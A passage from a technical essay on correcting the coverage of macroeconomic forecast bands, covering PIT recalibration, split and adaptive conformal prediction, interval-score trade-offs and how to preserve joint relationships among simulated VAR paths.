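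The same correction can narrow a band. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues found that the two-lag model's bands for output growth and inflation were too wide at eight quarters. If the forecast errors are normal, those bands should have been about a quarter narrower.

Estimating $G$ freely, without assuming a normal shape, allows for skewness and bias as well as width. But the ends of a 90% band depend on the outer 5% of the PITs on each side, and at 24 months these may all come from one or two episodes. If more than 5% of past PITs equal 1, as was probably the case for Grob and colleagues' 12-month VAR forecasts for the euro area, the corrected upper end lies beyond every simulated path, and the method gives no finite band. Fitting a beta distribution to the PITs is more stable because it has only two parameters, but values of exactly 0 and 1 must still be excluded or adjusted.

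By construction, a recalibrated 90% band covers about 90% of the outcomes used to recalibrate it. Testing it requires later outcomes, but splitting a 20-year record in half leaves only five non-overlapping 24-month forecasts in each half.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses past errors but assumes no distribution for them. The basic version, called split conformal prediction, works as follows.

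1. Take $m$ past errors at the required horizon, from forecasts whose model was estimated on other data.
2. Sort their absolute values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the value in position $(m+1) \times 0.9$, rounded up.
4. Add this value to the new forecast and subtract it to get the 90% band.

With 99 errors, the half-width of a 90% band is the 90th smallest absolute error. If these errors and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the outcome falls inside the band. This holds for any distribution and any sample size, however bad the forecasting model is.

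The forecaster can first divide each error by the predictive standard deviation to keep the VAR's information about when uncertainty is high. The method then produces a factor that scales the VAR's own band, as in the PIT example.

Errors of overlapping 24-month forecasts are not exchangeable, because their order carries information. Using only non-overlapping forecasts removes this problem if volatility is stable, but twenty years then provide only ten errors. The position in step 3 is $11 \times 0.9 = 9.9$, which rounds up to 10, so the band's half-width is the largest error in twenty years. With eight errors the method gives no finite 90% band, and a 95% band needs at least 19 errors, or 38 years of data.

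The guarantee is also an average over possible records, and a band built from a forecaster's single record may have coverage well above or below that average. With ten independent normal errors, average coverage is 91%. But the half-width has a 5% chance of being less than 1.13 standard deviations, which covers less than 74% of outcomes, and a 5% chance of exceeding 2.80, which covers more than 99%.

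*Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) extends conformal prediction to averages of several models. It notes that Bayesian averaged intervals generally need a correctly specified model for valid coverage, while conformal intervals do not. The conformal guarantee still requires exchangeable data.

### What adaptive versions promise

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops exchangeability and adjusts the band after every outcome. It changes the miss rate it aims for, $\alpha_t$, by the rule

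$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers a target of 10% to 5.5%, so the next band uses the 94.5% quantile of past errors. A hit raises the target to 10.5%.

For any sequence of outcomes, the average miss rate over $n$ forecasts is within $(1+2\gamma)/(\gamma n)$ of 10%. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and 240 one-month forecasts, this limit is 9 percentage points. Guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 points of 10% takes 440 forecasts, or 37 years. For 24-month forecasts split into 24 interleaved series, the same guarantee would take 880 years.

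These methods guarantee coverage only on average, so their bands can be much too narrow in one period and much too wide in the next. *Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows this for US consumer price inflation from 1950 to 2025, using a model with three lags. A standard method overcorrected, alternating between bands that covered too few outcomes and bands that were too wide. The paper's constrained versions gave smoother bands.

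Delay makes the overcorrection much worse. Suppose a forecaster applies the rule directly to 24-month forecasts issued every month, and one lasting shock pushes 24 successive outcomes outside their bands, all of which were issued before the first miss appeared. After three misses the target is below zero and the band is infinitely wide. After all 24 the target is −98%, and since each later hit raises it by only half a percentage point, the band stays infinite for about 16 years. Capping the target prevents this, but the proof of the guarantee then no longer applies.

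In *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, Oancea (2026) compared seven conformal methods on 48 series: inflation in the 27 EU countries and the euro area, 13 US macroeconomic and energy series, and seven daily financial series. Each method added an outcome to its calibration set only when a real forecaster would have seen it. Oancea's method gives more weight to past errors from recent or similar conditions and also adjusts the target miss rate. The fully adaptive method combines several values of $\gamma$, and the strongly adaptive one combines many short- and long-lived versions of the update. The table shows the methods' average coverage at a nominal 90%.

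| Steps ahead | Oancea's method | Fully adaptive | Strongly adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| 3 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| 6 | 87% | 84% | 80% |
| 12 | 84% | 82% | 79% |

Every method lost coverage as the horizon grew. At 12 steps, the two methods that do not adjust for hits and misses had the best interval scores, because feedback arrived too late to help the others. But at one step ahead, one of these two, which uses a fixed set of past errors, covered only 78% of outcomes on average and 52% for its worst series. At long horizons, Oancea's method sometimes gave infinitely wide bands, for up to 17% of forecasts on one series.

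Oancea tested no VARs and no 24-month forecasts. The main experiments, including the 12-step ones, used a machine-learning forecaster that Oancea trained only once. One step ahead, its median RMSE was about twice that of a simple linear autoregression. With the autoregression, coverage was 90% for Oancea's method and 89% for the strongly adaptive method. A VAR is more like the autoregression, so it might lose less coverage at 12 months than the machine-learning forecaster did, but Oancea did not test this.

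Giving recent errors more weight also reduces the effective sample, which is already small. If weights fall by 5% for each month of age, the effective sample never exceeds 39 equally weighted errors, however long the record is. At the 24-month horizon, 39 consecutive monthly errors include at most two whose forecast periods do not overlap.

### The price of a wider band

Widening a band makes it less sharp, which is worthwhile if past coverage was low because the band was too narrow, but not if it was low by chance. The table compares these two cases for a normal 90% band that covered 77% of past outcomes. It gives the expected interval score in units of the true forecast standard deviation, and lower scores are better.

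| Correction | True coverage is 77% | True coverage is 90% and the record was bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| 17% wider | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| 37% wider | 4.13 | 4.68 |

The full correction is best if the band was too narrow, but it is 13% worse than no correction if it was not. Widening the band by 17%, half the full correction on a logarithmic scale, is about 3% worse than the better choice in either case. At 24 months, twenty years of data can hardly distinguish the two cases, so a partial correction is a reasonable compromise.

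Corrections based on past errors also tend to fit the bands to the last crisis. In a window of 20 annual errors, one error four times the usual size raises the RMSE by 32%. Nominal 90% bands then cover 97% of ordinary outcomes for twenty years, until the error leaves the window and the bands abruptly narrow. Reifschneider and Tulip note that the Federal Reserve's figures implicitly assume a financial crisis like that of 2007–2009 every twenty years. Corrections also come late. The error of a 24-month forecast made in January 2021 became available only in January 2023, after US inflation had peaked.

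Widening every band by the same factor cannot fix coverage that varies with conditions. Suppose a band covers 88% of outcomes in calm periods and 44% in crises, and crises make up a quarter of the record. Overall coverage is then 77%. Raising it to 90% requires a band 58% wider, which covers 99% of outcomes in calm periods but still only 64% in crises.

### Bands without a joint model

A central bank can use a VAR's simulated paths to estimate how likely inflation is to stay above 3% while interest rates fall, or what output would do if rates stayed at 4%. Correcting each band separately produces a set of ranges without the joint distribution that these estimates require. Clark and colleagues, for example, model each variable separately and leave a joint version for future research.

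Noise can also make the separate corrections inconsistent with each other. In Reifschneider and Tulip's data, forecasts of current-year inflation made in the third quarter had a larger RMSE (0.80) than those made in the second (0.75), even though forecasters knew more by the third quarter. Symmetric bands can also reach impossible values. If the forecast for the Treasury bill rate two years ahead is 1%, a band of one RMSE extends to about −1%.

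A forecaster can preserve the relationships between series and months by keeping the ranks of the simulated paths when correcting the bands. The path with the 9,000th highest inflation in month 24 gets the 9,000th highest value from the corrected inflation distribution for that month, and the same rule applies to every series and month. Each band then has its corrected width, and paths with high inflation still tend to have high interest rates.

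Correcting each variable and month separately changes the economic relationships in the forecast paths. For example, interest rates might be on average 1.5 points higher for every extra point of inflation in the original paths. If the forecaster widens the inflation distribution by 37% and leaves the interest rate distribution alone, that figure falls to 1.1 points. The central bank then responds much less to inflation in the corrected paths, without any evidence for this in the data. Monthly changes along a path may also look unlike any that the model could produce, because each month has its own correction.

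Scaling all the VAR's shocks by one factor preserves these relationships, but it widens the bands at every horizon by the same proportion. If the one-month band was already right and only the 24-month band needed to be 37% wider, the one-month band would end up covering 98% of outcomes. For scenario analysis, it is therefore better to find and fix the fault in the model, even if bands based on past errors give better coverage for a published chart.
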